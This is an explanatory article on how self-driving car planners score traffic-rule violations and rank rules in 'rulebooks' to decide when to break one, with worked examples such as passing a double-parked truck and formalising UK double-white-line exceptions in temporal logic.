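# How self-driving cars can rank road rules and decide when to break one

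## Why a car cannot obey every road rule at once

In a self-driving car, software rather than a person steers, accelerates and brakes. Engineers want the car to hit nobody, obey traffic law, get its passengers to their destination and give them a smooth ride. On most stretches of road, it can do all of this at once. Occasionally it can't, so engineers need a method for deciding beforehand which requirement the car should give up.

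Suppose a delivery truck has double-parked on a narrow street with one lane in each direction and a solid centre line that drivers may not cross. A car behind the truck can get past only by crossing the line into the oncoming lane. A human driver would check for oncoming traffic and go round. If the law makes no exception for blocked lanes, a car that strictly obeyed the rule about the line would wait until the truck's driver came back, holding up the traffic behind it. Aptiv, a car-parts supplier that has worked on self-driving systems, gives a double-parked truck as an ordinary case of conflict between road rules, along with a jaywalker in front of a car that has a green light.

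Rules can also conflict on an open road. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) describes a highway with a limit of 65 mph where most people drive at 80. A car can obey the limit or keep up with traffic, and either choice may raise the risk of an accident.

One remedy would be to write exceptions into the rules, such as "never cross the line unless a stationary vehicle blocks the lane and the oncoming lane is clear." In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) judge this cumbersome and often intractable, because rules can conflict in so many combinations. Twenty rules, each either kept or broken, allow about a million combinations. So the car usually has to resolve conflicts on the road, while it is planning.

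### How a planner chooses a course

The planner is the part of the software that decides where the car goes next. It uses a map, the car's position and speed, and a prediction of how other road users will move to generate trajectories, which are possible courses of motion for the next few seconds. It scores each trajectory together with the other road users' predicted movements, follows the best one for a moment, and then repeats the process with new information.

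In *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022) built a planner of this kind and ran it in simulation on a desktop computer. It has six basic actions, which combine accelerating or braking at 5 m/s² with steering left, right or straight ahead. The planner applies each action for two time-steps, then branches into all six again, for five rounds in total, which gives 6<sup>5</sup> or 7,776 trajectories. Building this tree and choosing the best branch took less than 0.04 seconds. The chosen trajectory is still crude, so a second stage adjusts its accelerations and steering angles to improve the score further. The planner produced roughly 7 to 10 plans per second.

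Behind the double-parked truck, most branches of such a tree would be useless because they end in the truck or on the pavement. A few would stop behind the truck, and a few would go round it. Frequent replanning makes going round safer, since the planner can abandon the manoeuvre a fraction of a second after a cyclist comes into view. Whether going round is better than stopping depends entirely on the scoring.

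To score trajectories, engineers write each demand as a rule. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) defines a rule as a function that gives every trajectory a violation score, which is zero for full compliance and grows with the seriousness of the breach. Traffic laws, comfort and progress towards the destination can all be written as rules. The trajectory that stops behind the truck has a score of zero for the centre line and a high score for progress, while the one that goes round the truck has the reverse. A planner must then choose between these two lists of scores, and both of the usual designs have trouble doing so.

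### Hard constraints and the empty set

The stricter design divides the rules into hard and soft constraints. The planner rejects any trajectory that breaks a hard constraint, then chooses among the rest by penalizing those that break soft constraints. This design appeals to people who have to vouch for the car, because they can name things it will never do as long as it has an alternative.

If the centre line is a hard constraint, the planner's first step rejects every trajectory round the truck. Stopping is still allowed, so the car stops. A tenth of a second later, the planner repeats the procedure and gets the same result. However much weight the soft constraint on progress has by then, it only ranks trajectories that have passed the first step, and none of those goes round the truck. The car therefore waits for as long as the truck is there, even though no component has malfunctioned.

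The problem is worse when even stopping breaks a hard constraint. One of the constraints in the planning system *DRIVE* is a minimum distance of 10 m to the car in front. *DRIVE* (2025) reports a run on recorded traffic in which the gap fell below 10 m for some time and the planner's optimisation problem became infeasible, meaning that no trajectory satisfied every constraint. A car that is 9 m behind another cannot be 10 m behind it an instant later, however it brakes, so every trajectory breaks the constraint at its first moment. Easing off gently would be better than driving on, but a solver that requires every constraint to be met cannot return that trajectory.

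Parked vehicles can also make it impossible to obey every rule. In a scenario from *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a car encounters two parked vehicles, with pedestrians standing nearby and another car moving in the adjacent lane. The control problem has no solution when every rule is in force. The procedure finds a feasible trajectory once it relaxes the least important rule, which sets a minimum speed.

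Engineers can add a fallback for when the car cannot meet every hard constraint. In the design by Halder and colleagues, a nominal planner first searches for a trajectory that satisfies everything. If there is none, a repair step may try to fix the plan. If that fails too, another planner searches for the trajectory with the smallest violation, which an operator or an automatic check must approve before the car executes it. Without approval, the car performs a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. Someone still has to define "smallest violation", and hard constraints don't help with that. Censi and colleagues go further and eliminate infeasibility. Their planner scores every trajectory and rejects none in advance, so the car takes the least bad one even if all of them are terrible.

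### What a weighted sum puts up for sale

The other usual design is the weighted sum, which according to Halder and colleagues is the most common way of setting priorities. The planner multiplies each violation score by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and picks the trajectory with the lowest total. It can always pick one, because at least one trajectory has the lowest total. Standard optimisation software also handles a single number well.

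This scoring method can even handle the truck. If crossing the line carries a penalty of 50 points and every second of delay adds 1, the car goes round whenever it expects to wait more than 50 seconds. Most people would probably find that reasonable. But the same arithmetic also applies to things that should not be traded for time.

An invented example shows how. A cyclist has stopped next to the truck, and the car can only get by if it passes 0.3 m closer to her than the clearance rule requires. The truck will leave in 400 seconds. (A real planner would need an estimate of that wait from somewhere, since it looks only a few seconds ahead; the example grants it one.) The engineers have chosen this cost:

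cost = 1,000 × metres of missing clearance + 1 × seconds of delay

Passing the cyclist too closely carries a penalty of 1,000 × 0.3 = 300, and waiting carries a penalty of 400, so the car squeezes past. If the engineers multiply the weight on clearance by ten, the penalty for squeezing past rises to 3,000 and the car waits. But this only moves the break-even point from a wait of 300 seconds to one of 3,000. However large the weight, a long enough delay will still outweigh the safety margin. If the truck's driver is away for an hour, the car squeezes past again.

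The higher weight also causes problems in other situations. At 10,000 points per metre, a shortfall of 2 cm adds 200 points to the penalty, so the car would rather wait over three minutes than pass 2 cm closer than the rule prescribes, which is absurd if its sensors cannot measure 2 cm reliably. Halder and colleagues have this sort of problem in mind when they write that weights depend heavily on the scenario and are laborious to tune. They add a more technical objection, that some reasonable compromises will never be chosen whatever the weights. Suppose the car in the example could also wait 300 seconds until the cyclist has shifted a little and then pass 0.1 m too close. Neither of the other two options is better in both waiting time and clearance. Yet this option has a lower penalty than simply waiting only if the weight on clearance is below 1,000 per metre, and a lower penalty than squeezing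 past at once only if the weight is above 1,500. No weight satisfies both conditions, so no weighted sum will select it.

Engineers can make it harder for delay to outweigh clearance by giving clearance a very large weight. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) is built on this idea. For any two given decisions, a lower rule can no longer outweigh a higher one once its relative weight is small enough. But once the weights are fixed, a longer delay or a smaller shortfall in clearance can let delay outweigh clearance again. A fixed weight always works only if delay has a maximum and differences in clearance have a minimum. For example, if delay counts for at most 3,600 seconds and clearance counts in steps of 0.1 m, any weight above 36,000 per metre is enough. Engineers who choose such a weight have in effect decided that clearance comes before delay, and are using the weight to encode that decision.

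### Ranking the rules instead

The third design makes that decision explicit. Engineers rank the rules in a "rulebook", and when the car cannot satisfy them all, it violates the less important ones first. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, gives the example of a car merging onto a highway. Avoiding a collision ranks above keeping a three-second gap, so the car may shorten the gap to prevent a crash but may never cause a crash to preserve the gap. Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal* reports her objections to both of the usual designs. A weighted sum treats safety as one more item to trade off, and combining everything into a single number makes it hard to tell why the car acted as it did. Hard constraints give no guidance when a pedestrian steps off the kerb and the car can only brake, and perhaps hit him, or swerve, and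 perhaps hit an oncoming car. Ranking largely reconciles this second objection with her statement in the same article that safety should be "a hard limit that the system never crosses". No amount of comfort or saved time can justify breaking the top rule, but if breaking it is unavoidable, the planner can still make the violation as small as possible. The article is a university's account of its own researcher's work, which is a reason for caution about its claim that the method outperforms standard planners where those fail. That caution does not extend to the logical point that conflicting hard constraints leave the car with no permitted action.

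Even with a ranking, three separate questions remain before the car can pass the truck: which rule it can break, by how much, and who decides.

Published rankings disagree about which rule should yield, even when they are equally clear. Halder and colleagues consider a case much like the double-parked truck, in which a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane. They rank avoiding collisions first, making progress second and staying in the lane third. Their best trajectory therefore crosses the lane boundary, passes the vehicle and returns, and it ranks above one that stays in the lane and makes little progress. Wongpiromsarn, in an example about pedestrians, ranks lane-keeping above the flow of traffic. If that order were applied to the double-parked truck without any tolerance, the car would stay behind the truck, just as it would under a hard constraint.

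A car that has to cross the line could do so by 20 cm or by two metres, for two seconds or for ten. The violation score has to reflect which is worse, and which differences are too small to matter. Halder and colleagues give the example of two trajectories that score 3.005 and 3.006 on the more important rule, and 100 and 2 on the less important one. Strict ranking picks the first trajectory because it scores 0.001 lower on the more important rule, even though it does far worse on the other. Unless someone adds a tolerance, a ranking can therefore give as absurd a result over 2 cm as the overweighted sum did.

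Konstantin Slutsky, a mathematician who worked on rulebooks with Wongpiromsarn, suggests in the Iowa State article that the law could set a few base priorities and let manufacturers add others that are consistent with them. For example, a law might put avoiding harm to people and property first, but leave manufacturers to decide whether staying in the lane matters more than staying away from the kerb. The public, the regulator and the manufacturer might not agree even on the base priorities.

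### Why this is not the trolley problem

Discussions of ethics and self-driving cars often turn to the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Somebody dies whatever the bystander does, and the bystander knows exactly who. Censi and colleagues write that for a self-driving car such problems are "not idle philosophical speculations" but something to solve in a split second, and a rulebook would return an answer to one. The car behind the truck faces a different kind of problem, because it has at least one option that harms nobody and can wait and look before it commits itself. It has to weigh crossing a painted line against delaying other people by some minutes.

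Rules can also conflict when a car cannot be sure what people will do. In Wongpiromsarn's pedestrian example, a car drives at 15 m/s towards a group of people on the pavement 25 m ahead. She sets the probability that none of them will enter the road, whatever the car does, at 98%, and the probability that someone will step out regardless at 0.1%. In the remaining cases, it depends on whether the car slows down, which a pedestrian may take as an invitation to cross. The car can keep its speed and course, or it can move one metre out of its lane and avoid a collision even if someone steps out. It must choose between a certain, minor breach of a lane rule and a small chance of hitting someone. Cars face such choices all day, nearly always without harm to anyone.

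Wongpiromsarn based one example on an incident in Romania, in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving into the opposite lane to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road. Passing a double-parked truck also takes a car into the oncoming lane, so the car may break the rule against crossing the line but must still obey the rule against collisions.

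## Measuring how badly a rule is broken

Traffic laws seldom grade violations by severity, so engineers have to do this themselves to turn a law into a violation score. For example, a 45 km/h limit forbids driving at both 46 and 90, but it doesn't specify whether two seconds far above the limit are worse than ten seconds just above it. How engineers score such cases when they write the planner's rules can change what the car does.

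### One speed limit, three scores

Censi and colleagues write the 45 km/h limit in three ways. The crudest score is 0 if the car stays below the limit throughout and 1 if it doesn't. They see little practical use in it, because a planner may have to break a rule to follow a more important one, and the score should then still favour a mild breach over a gross one. This score is 1 for both, so once a car has reached 46 km/h, the rule gives the planner no reason to slow down again.

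A better score is the time that the car spends above the limit. Their most detailed version multiplies that time by the excess speed:

score = seconds above 45 km/h × (highest speed − 45 km/h)

In an invented example, a car can overtake a tractor in two ways. In the "sprint", it spends 2 seconds at 65 km/h. In the "crawl", it spends 10 seconds at 48 km/h.

| Score | Sprint: 2 s at 65 km/h | Crawl: 10 s at 48 km/h | Lower score |
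|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or not | 1 | 1 | neither |
| Time above the limit | 2 | 10 | sprint |
| Time × excess speed | 2 × 20 = 40 | 10 × 3 = 30 | crawl |

The limit and the two trajectories are the same in every row, yet the planner's choice flips between the last two.

Multiplying time by excess speed also has a weakness, because it applies the highest excess speed to the whole time over the limit. Where the limit is 45 km/h, a car that does 46 km/h for 9.5 seconds and 65 km/h for half a second scores 10 × 20 = 200. So does a car that does 65 km/h for the full 10 seconds. Adding up the excess moment by moment would give 19.5 for the first car and 200 for the second.

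*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for testing driving software, squares the highest excess and ignores duration, so the sprint scores 400 and the crawl 9. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) squares the excess at every moment, averages the squares over the whole trajectory and takes the square root. If both trajectories last 20 seconds, the sprint scores 6.3 and the crawl 2.1, before a final scaling by the car's top speed. Squaring makes large excesses count disproportionately, which seems right for a limit meant to make crashes milder, since a car's kinetic energy also grows with the square of its speed.

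### Collisions, lanes and clearance

Censi and colleagues propose scoring a collision by the kinetic energy it transfers to human bodies. If the car can no longer avoid hitting someone, a planner that minimizes this score will still slow the car as much as it can. If we assume for simplicity that the impact brings a 75 kg person up to the car's own speed, the person receives about 7.2 kJ at 50 km/h and about 1.8 kJ at 25 km/h. Halving the speed therefore cuts the score to a quarter, whereas under a yes-or-no rule against collisions the two crashes would count as equally bad.

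Energy is still only a proxy for injury. Under the same simplification, a 25 kg child hit by a car at 50 km/h receives 2.4 kJ, the same as the adult would receive at 29 km/h, but few people would call those crashes equally bad. Dividing the energy by body weight would fix this particular problem. Chang and colleagues use a different total, the energy the car loses plus the energy the pedestrian or cyclist gains. For a crash between vehicles, they add the energy that each vehicle loses.

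For lane keeping, the obvious measure is how far the car crosses the line. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, a car that reaches at most 1 m into the left lane scores 1 m. For their rule about staying on the correct side of the road, Chang and colleagues measure how many square metres of the car are on the wrong side at each time-step and add these up. For their separate rule on lane keeping, they only count the time-steps in which any part of the car is outside its lane.

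Area stops being informative once the whole car has left the road. A car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide then has 8.1 m² outside the drivable area, whether it is 10 cm from the edge or 10 m. A planner using area alone would have no reason to keep the car near the road. To handle this case, which a plain prohibition leaves out, Chang and colleagues add the square of the car's distance from the drivable area, in metres, for a total of 8.11 at 10 cm and 108.1 at 10 m.

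Clearance rules score the missing distance between the car and someone else. In the version by Xiao and colleagues, the required distance from a pedestrian grows with the car's speed:

required clearance = fixed distance + time constant × speed

Suppose a car must keep a clearance of 1 m plus the distance it travels in 0.1 seconds. At 36 km/h (10 m/s) it must keep 2 m away, so if it passes at 1.5 m, it is 0.5 m short. At 18 km/h it needs only 1.5 m, so the same gap is enough. A car with no room to move over can therefore comply by slowing down. Xiao and colleagues divide the shortfall by the clearance required at the car's top speed and square the result. The score falls between 0 and 1, like the scores for their other rules, so they can compare breaches of two rules of equal rank.

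### Combining moments and people

These measures mostly describe one moment and one other road user, but a trajectory contains many moments and a street may contain many road users. Xiao and colleagues score each moment with respect to each road user, combine the moments into a score per road user, and then combine those scores into a total. For each combination, engineers can take the maximum, a sum or an average.

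Suppose the car can get past the double-parked truck by squeezing by, 0.2 m over the line for 10 seconds, or by swinging out, 2 m over the line for 2 seconds. Squeezing by is the smaller violation if engineers measure the greatest distance over the line, 0.2 m against 2 m. Swinging out is smaller if they count time-steps outside the lane, as Chang and colleagues do, because squeezing by takes five times as many. Squeezing by is smaller again if they add up the distance over time, which gives 2 metre-seconds against 4.

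The same thing happens with several people. Suppose a car can pass five pedestrians either 0.5 m too close to one of them or 0.3 m too close to all five. The second option scores better by the maximum (0.3 against 0.5), but the first scores better by the sum (0.5 against 1.5). For the gaps to other vehicles, Chang and colleagues use the maximum by default and offer the sum as an alternative. They explain that the maximum works against any single extreme breach, while the sum penalizes a trajectory with many small ones. Xiao and colleagues combine the two ideas in their pedestrian rule. They take the score at the worst moment for each pedestrian, square it, average the squares over all pedestrians and take the square root. Before scaling, this gives 0.22 for the first option and 0.30 for the second.

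When a rule averages violations over everyone in the scene, people whom the car passes at a safe distance lower the score. Under the pedestrian rule of Xiao and colleagues, passing 0.5 m too close to a lone pedestrian scores 0.5 before scaling. If 99 other people are standing well clear, the same pass scores 0.05. This doesn't affect the choice between trajectories in one scene, since the number of pedestrians is the same for all of them. But it matters if an inspector compares recorded drives from different streets with one fixed threshold, because the same mistake will score a tenth as much on the busy street.

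Averaging over time can also hide how long a delay lasts. Xiao and colleagues score violations of a minimum-speed rule by averaging over the trajectory. A car that stands still throughout gets the highest violation score, 1, whether the trajectory lasts ten seconds or ten minutes. The score reflects what share of the time the car was too slow, and by how much, but not how many minutes the people behind it lost.

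A small error in a formula can even reverse a rule. In the appendix by Xiao and colleagues, the formula for a smooth ride subtracts the car's actual acceleration from the permitted acceleration. As printed, it gives a car driving at constant speed on a straight road a worse score than a car braking hard on the same road. In the table of rules by Chang and colleagues, the score for time to collision with another vehicle repeats the braking formula for pedestrians from the row above. Both are presumably misprints that never reached the software. But a planner would apply such a formula as written, and only someone who tried out a few trajectories by hand would notice the error.

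### Traffic law in temporal logic

So far, each rule has come with a formula made to measure. Temporal logic is a more systematic alternative. It is a formal language for statements about what holds over time, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023), in *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving*, survey its use for cars and give this example:

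always (pedestrian on the road → (slow down until pedestrian on the pavement))

The arrow means "if … then". Linear temporal logic, the simplest version, describes only the order of events, so it can't express "within five seconds". Metric temporal logic adds durations, and signal temporal logic adds measured quantities such as speed. In signal temporal logic, the speed limit is simply "always (speed < 45 km/h)" over the whole trajectory.

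Researchers most often choose signal temporal logic for road rules, according to Mehdipour and colleagues, and a main attraction is that every formula comes with a robustness score. The score starts from a margin at each moment, here 45 km/h minus the car's speed. "Always" takes the smallest margin over time and "eventually" the largest, while "and" takes the smaller of two margins and "or" the larger. A car at a steady 40 km/h has a robustness of +5, the crawl has −3 and the sprint −20. To get violation scores, an engineer replaces positive values with zero and drops the minus signs from the rest, which gives 0, 3 and 20.

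The engineer can therefore score any rule the language can express without inventing a new measure each time. But the score for an "always" rule depends only on the worst moment, so driving at 65 km/h for 2 seconds has the same robustness as doing so for 2 minutes. Xiao and colleagues object to this, and add that such scores are not differentiable. Their control method needs smooth functions, but a slight change in steering can shift the worst moment from one point of the trajectory to another, which puts a kink in the score. They borrow the idea of robustness but choose their own ways of combining moments. Chang and colleagues do much the same when they add a distance to the area outside the road.

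Several groups have put real traffic law into this form. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) consider traffic rules "fuzzy and not well defined", so in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* they formalise German rules for dual carriageways in linear temporal logic and check the result against a public dataset. Mehdipour and colleagues report that each of these formulas has the form "always (premise → conclusion)". Applying a formula to actual driving also requires a test for every term in it. For example, "vehicle i accelerates" becomes "vehicle i accelerates at more than a<sub>lim</sub>", and somebody has to choose the value of a<sub>lim</sub>.

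Mehdipour and colleagues also describe work from the same year by Maierhofer and colleagues, who wrote the rules for German motorways in metric temporal logic. They drew on the German road traffic regulations, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic (an international treaty) and court decisions. Their need for court decisions suggests that much of a rule's meaning is not in its text.

Researchers have formalised traffic rules for one kind of road or manoeuvre at a time, and no one seems close to a complete formal version of any country's traffic code. *TR2MTL* (2024) lists formalisations written by hand for motorways, intersections, safe distances and overtaking. Chang and colleagues call their 19 rules the most extensive collection of formalised rules so far, though some of these concern comfort and progress rather than traffic law. By comparison, one chapter of the British Highway Code, the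 official guide for road users, has 56 numbered rules, a few of which cover things like headlights and litter.

Formalising rules can also help find conflicts between them before a car meets them. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) outlines a method. The researchers separate what a rule requires in space from what it requires in time, draw the sequence of steps as a diagram, and turn the diagram into a timed automaton, a kind of state machine with clocks. They propose running the automata for different rules side by side to find situations where the rules clash.

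Translating rules by hand is slow. *TR2MTL* uses a large language model to turn sentences of traffic law into metric temporal logic, which could save a lot of work. Someone still has to choose a<sub>lim</sub> and, as the two misprints show, check the output against example trajectories, because a well-formed formula can have a condition the wrong way round.

### When crossing the line is no violation

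A violation score should count only what the law forbids. The double-parked truck posed a dilemma because the law in the example had no exception for blocked lanes, but British law has one. Rule 129, in The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, forbids drivers to cross double white lines when the nearer line is solid, except to reach adjoining premises or a side road when it is safe. If necessary, and if the road is clear, they may also cross to pass a stationary vehicle, or to overtake a bicycle, a horse or a road maintenance vehicle travelling at 10 mph (16 km/h) or less.

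A stopped delivery truck counts as a stationary vehicle, so a car on a British street with such a line can pass it safely and out of necessity under a legal exception. The car commits no violation, and its score for the line rule should be zero. In a justified violation, the rule still applies and the score is positive, but the planner accepts it because every alternative breaks something more important. The car may follow the same path in both cases, but its operator has to explain breaking the law only in the second.

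The regulations behind rule 129 go further than the guide. In *The significance of particular signs in Schedule 9*, paragraph 9 sets out eight exceptions, each on condition that crossing is safe and necessary. Besides those in rule 129, they cover avoiding an accident, circumstances outside the driver's control, and directions from a police constable, traffic officer or traffic warden. An engineer who encoded only the guide would record a breach every time a car swerved over the line to avoid a crash. Gathered into one formula, the rule looks like this:

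always (over the solid line → safe and necessary and (entering premises or a side road, or passing a stationary vehicle, or overtaking a cycle, horse or maintenance vehicle at 10 mph or less, or avoiding an accident, or circumstances outside the driver's control, or following an officer's directions))

Engineers could set the score at each moment to the distance over the line if the condition after the arrow fails, and to zero otherwise. Deciding when the condition fails is the hard part.

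Suppose the truck pulls away while the car is alongside it. The truck is no longer stationary, and a truck moving at 5 mph is not on the list of slow vehicles that drivers may overtake. If the software tests the exception only when the car first crosses the line, the car is still following the rule. If it tests at every moment, as "always" requires, a violation begins when the truck moves, and both finishing the pass and dropping back will add to it. The exception for circumstances outside the driver's control may well cover this, but a programmer can't tell from the text whether it does.

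The speed figure causes trouble too. When a car is 1.5 m over the line to overtake a cyclist, its score is zero if she is doing 9.9 mph and 1.5 m if she is doing 10.1, and the car's sensors may be unable to tell the two apart. (Even the conversion matters a little at this precision: 10 mph is 16.09 km/h, so a programmer who copies the guide's rounded 16 km/h makes the exception slightly too narrow.)

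Robustness would avoid the sudden jump, but its score would depend on the units used. An "if … then" formula holds if its first part is false or its second part is true, so the violation is the smaller of the two shortfalls. If a car is 0.5 m over the line and a cyclist is 1 km/h too fast, the violation is the smaller of 0.5 and 1, which is 0.5. If the cyclist's speed is measured in metres per second instead, the excess is 0.28 and the violation falls to 0.28. Engineers can avoid this by first putting distances and speeds on a common scale, which means deciding how many centimetres over the line are as bad as 1 km/h of a cyclist's speed.

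The formula above builds every exception into the rule. Defeasible logic makes each exception a separate rule, which is closer to how people usually state law. In ordinary logic, "cars must not cross this line" and "this car may cross this line" contradict each other. In defeasible logic, a rule's conclusion holds unless a stronger rule defeats it, and a specific rule normally defeats a general one. Permission to pass a stationary vehicle therefore defeats the general ban on crossing the line, and a police officer's signal to stop defeats that permission. To add an exception, a programmer writes one new rule and states which rules it overrides, without changing the old ones.

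This partly answers Halder and colleagues' objection that engineers cannot write out exceptions for every combination of rules. Engineers don't have to invent the law's own exceptions, which are published and few. The solid line has eight. The conflicts that the law doesn't provide for are the intractable part, and they still need a ranking. But a ranking and an exception affect the score differently. When one rule outranks another in a rulebook, the lower rule keeps its positive score, so the planner still keeps the breach as small as possible. When an exception defeats a rule, that rule's score drops to zero, whether the car is 20 cm over the line or 2 m. Other rules, such as clearance from oncoming traffic, then have to keep the car close to the truck. Alternatively, engineers could use the word "necessary" to score only the distance beyond what the car needs to get past.

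### Safe distance and unreasonable delay

"Necessary" is one of several words in traffic law that have no numerical definition. A car waiting at a red light is also a stationary vehicle, so in rule 129 it is mainly this word that stops a self-driving car from treating an ordinary queue as an obstruction and driving past it on the wrong side. To apply it, the software has to know why the vehicle in front has stopped, which is a problem of perception and prediction that a more exact formula won't solve.

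"Safe distance" is easier because the Highway Code gives figures for it, but they conflict. Under rule 126, it is safest never to get closer to the vehicle in front than the overall stopping distance. The same rule recommends a gap of at least two seconds on high-speed roads, at least twice that on wet roads and up to ten times as much on ice. A car that takes 1 second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 30 + 75 = 105 m to stop from 30 m/s (67 mph), but a two-second gap at that speed is only 60 m. If the car is 80 m behind another, it satisfies the two-second rule with 20 m to spare but is 25 m short of its stopping distance.

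The two-second gap fits the kind of clearance rule that Xiao and colleagues use, with a fixed distance of zero and a time constant of 2 seconds. The stopping distance fits a simple variant that adds a term proportional to the square of the speed. An engineer still has to choose between them, and other drivers will move into the longer gap if the car keeps it.

"Unreasonable delay" is harder to score. Rule 144 forbids driving without reasonable consideration for other road users but gives no number of seconds, so engineers have to choose their own measure. One defensible choice is to ignore the first 30 seconds behind an obstruction and count each further second as 1, so that a 90-second wait scores 60. It is also defensible to multiply that score by the number of vehicles waiting, which raises it to 600 for a queue of ten cars.

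Censi and colleagues suggest another source for such numbers. Engineers can set a parameter like the minimum clearance from an obstacle by hand, but the researchers think it is well suited to being learned from data, so that the car adapts to the local driving culture. They argue that this cannot compromise safety as long as the rules that protect safety stay at the top of the ranking. That holds only if the content of those top rules is not also learned from data, and a minimum clearance is close to being one of them. Data on how people drive also reflect what drivers tolerate, which may differ from what the law requires. In Wongpiromsarn's example, most people drive 80 mph on a highway with a limit of 65. A car that learned its tolerance for speeding from that traffic would not count driving 15 mph over the limit as a violation.

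## Putting the rules in order of priority

Once every rule has a violation score, designers still have to decide which rules matter more. They record these priorities in a rulebook, but they don't have to rank every rule against every other.

Engineers ranked driving rules before rulebooks existed. Wongpiromsarn describes earlier planners whose designers wrote every rule in temporal logic, placed all the rules in one order of importance, and measured each breach by how long it lasted. In 2019 Censi and colleagues dropped both restrictions. They gave each rule its own violation score and allowed pairs of rules with no ranking between them. They worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving car developer owned by Aptiv, where the production code had about 15 rules. By their estimate, complete coverage of the road rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rarities such as "do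 not scare farm animals", in about a dozen priority groups. (They also caution that what they describe may not match the companies' products.)

Work on rulebooks continued at Motional, another self-driving car developer. *Safety of the Intended Driving Behavior Using Rulebooks* (2021) connects them to SOTIF, a process the car industry uses to find hazards that arise even when no component fails. SOTIF begins with a full description of what the car is meant to do. Nobody can list the correct steering and braking for every situation, so the paper proposes using a rulebook as the description.

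### Ranked, equal or incomparable

A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a priority relation between them. The relation must be a preorder, which means that every rule ranks at least as high as itself, and that if rule 1 ranks at least as high as rule 2, and rule 2 at least as high as rule 3, then rule 1 ranks at least as high as rule 3.

This leaves three possibilities for any two rules, and Wongpiromsarn gives an example of each. Avoiding collisions ranks above using turn signals correctly. Staying within the drivable area and respecting the direction of the lane are equal, because each ranks at least as high as the other. The safety of property and the safety of animals are incomparable, because neither ranks at least as high as the other.

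Equal rules have the same ranking relative to every other rule, so any rule that outranks one also outranks the other. Incomparable rules can differ in how they rank against other rules. In an example by Censi and colleagues, rules 1 and 2 are incomparable, but rule 1 ranks above rule 3 and rule 2 does not.

The priority relation compares rules, but a planner has to compare trajectories. Censi and colleagues get from one to the other with this definition:

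x is at least as good as y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less.

If this holds in one direction only, one trajectory is better than the other. If it holds in both directions, the two are equally good, which happens only when they have the same score on every rule. If it holds in neither direction, they are incomparable. When every rule ranks strictly above or below every other, the definition gives the lexicographic order, in which the planner compares two trajectories by the most important rule and uses lower rules only to break ties.

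### Why preferences cannot run in a circle

Some reasonable-looking ways of comparing trajectories leave a planner without a best one. Suppose clearance from a cyclist ranks above delay, but a designer tells the planner to ignore differences in clearance of 3 cm or less. In an invented example, the car has three options:

| Trajectory | Missing clearance | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 cm | 30 s |
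| B | 2 cm | 20 s |
| C | 4 cm | 10 s |

B beats A, because the 2 cm difference doesn't count and B is quicker. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C, because a 4 cm difference does count. So whichever trajectory the planner picks, another one beats it.

Censi and colleagues prove that a rulebook can't produce such a circle. They have to show that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. That means finding, for any rule that x violates more than z does, a higher rule that x violates less than z does.

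We are looking for a rule that x violates less than z does. On the rule we start from, x and y must have different scores, or y and z must. Suppose x and y differ. Then x does better than y on this rule or, by the definition, on a higher one. If y does no worse than z on the rule where x does better than y, x also does better than z there and the search ends. Otherwise, by the definition, y does better than z on a still higher rule. If x does no worse than y on that rule, the search ends there. If x does worse, then by the definition x does better than y on a higher rule again, and we repeat the same steps. Each step moves to a higher rule and the number of rules is finite, so the search must succeed. The case where y and z differ works the same way.

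This rules out the circle, because if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is at least as good as C, so C can't be better than A.

The proof failed in the cyclist example because the designer built the tolerance into the comparison. A designer can build it into the score instead, by counting only the missing clearance beyond 3 cm. A and B then score 0 and C scores 1, so B is the best of the three.

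### Four ways past an obstacle

The absence of circles doesn't guarantee a single winner. Censi and colleagues show this with a car that finds an obstacle in its lane and has four trajectories to choose from. Trajectory a ends behind the obstacle. Trajectory b squeezes past within the lane. Trajectories c and d both cross the lane boundary and pass with good clearance, but d takes a longer path. For simplicity, three of the four rules score only 0 or 1:

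| Trajectory | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | second shortest |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | second longest |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

The rulebook puts blockage at the top and path length at the bottom. Lane keeping and clearance lie between them and are incomparable.

Trajectory b is better than trajectory a because it does better on blockage, which ranks above path length, the only rule on which b does worse. Trajectory c is also better than a. It does worse on lane keeping and path length, but it does better on blockage, which ranks above both. Trajectories c and d have the same first three scores, but c is shorter, so c is better.

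That leaves b and c. Trajectory b violates clearance more than c does, and c violates lane keeping more than b does. Each could make up for its violation only by doing better on a higher-ranked rule. Blockage is the only rule ranked above either clearance or lane keeping, and both trajectories score 0 on it, so neither is at least as good as the other. The shorter path of b doesn't help it, because path length ranks below clearance.

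Ranking lane keeping against clearance completes the order. If lane keeping ranks higher, the order from best to worst is b, c, d, a, and the car squeezes past. If clearance ranks higher, the order is c, d, b, a, and the car crosses the boundary. Censi and colleagues ran both versions with the planner for nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe, using the actual shortfall in metres as the clearance score. The planned paths differed in the same way.

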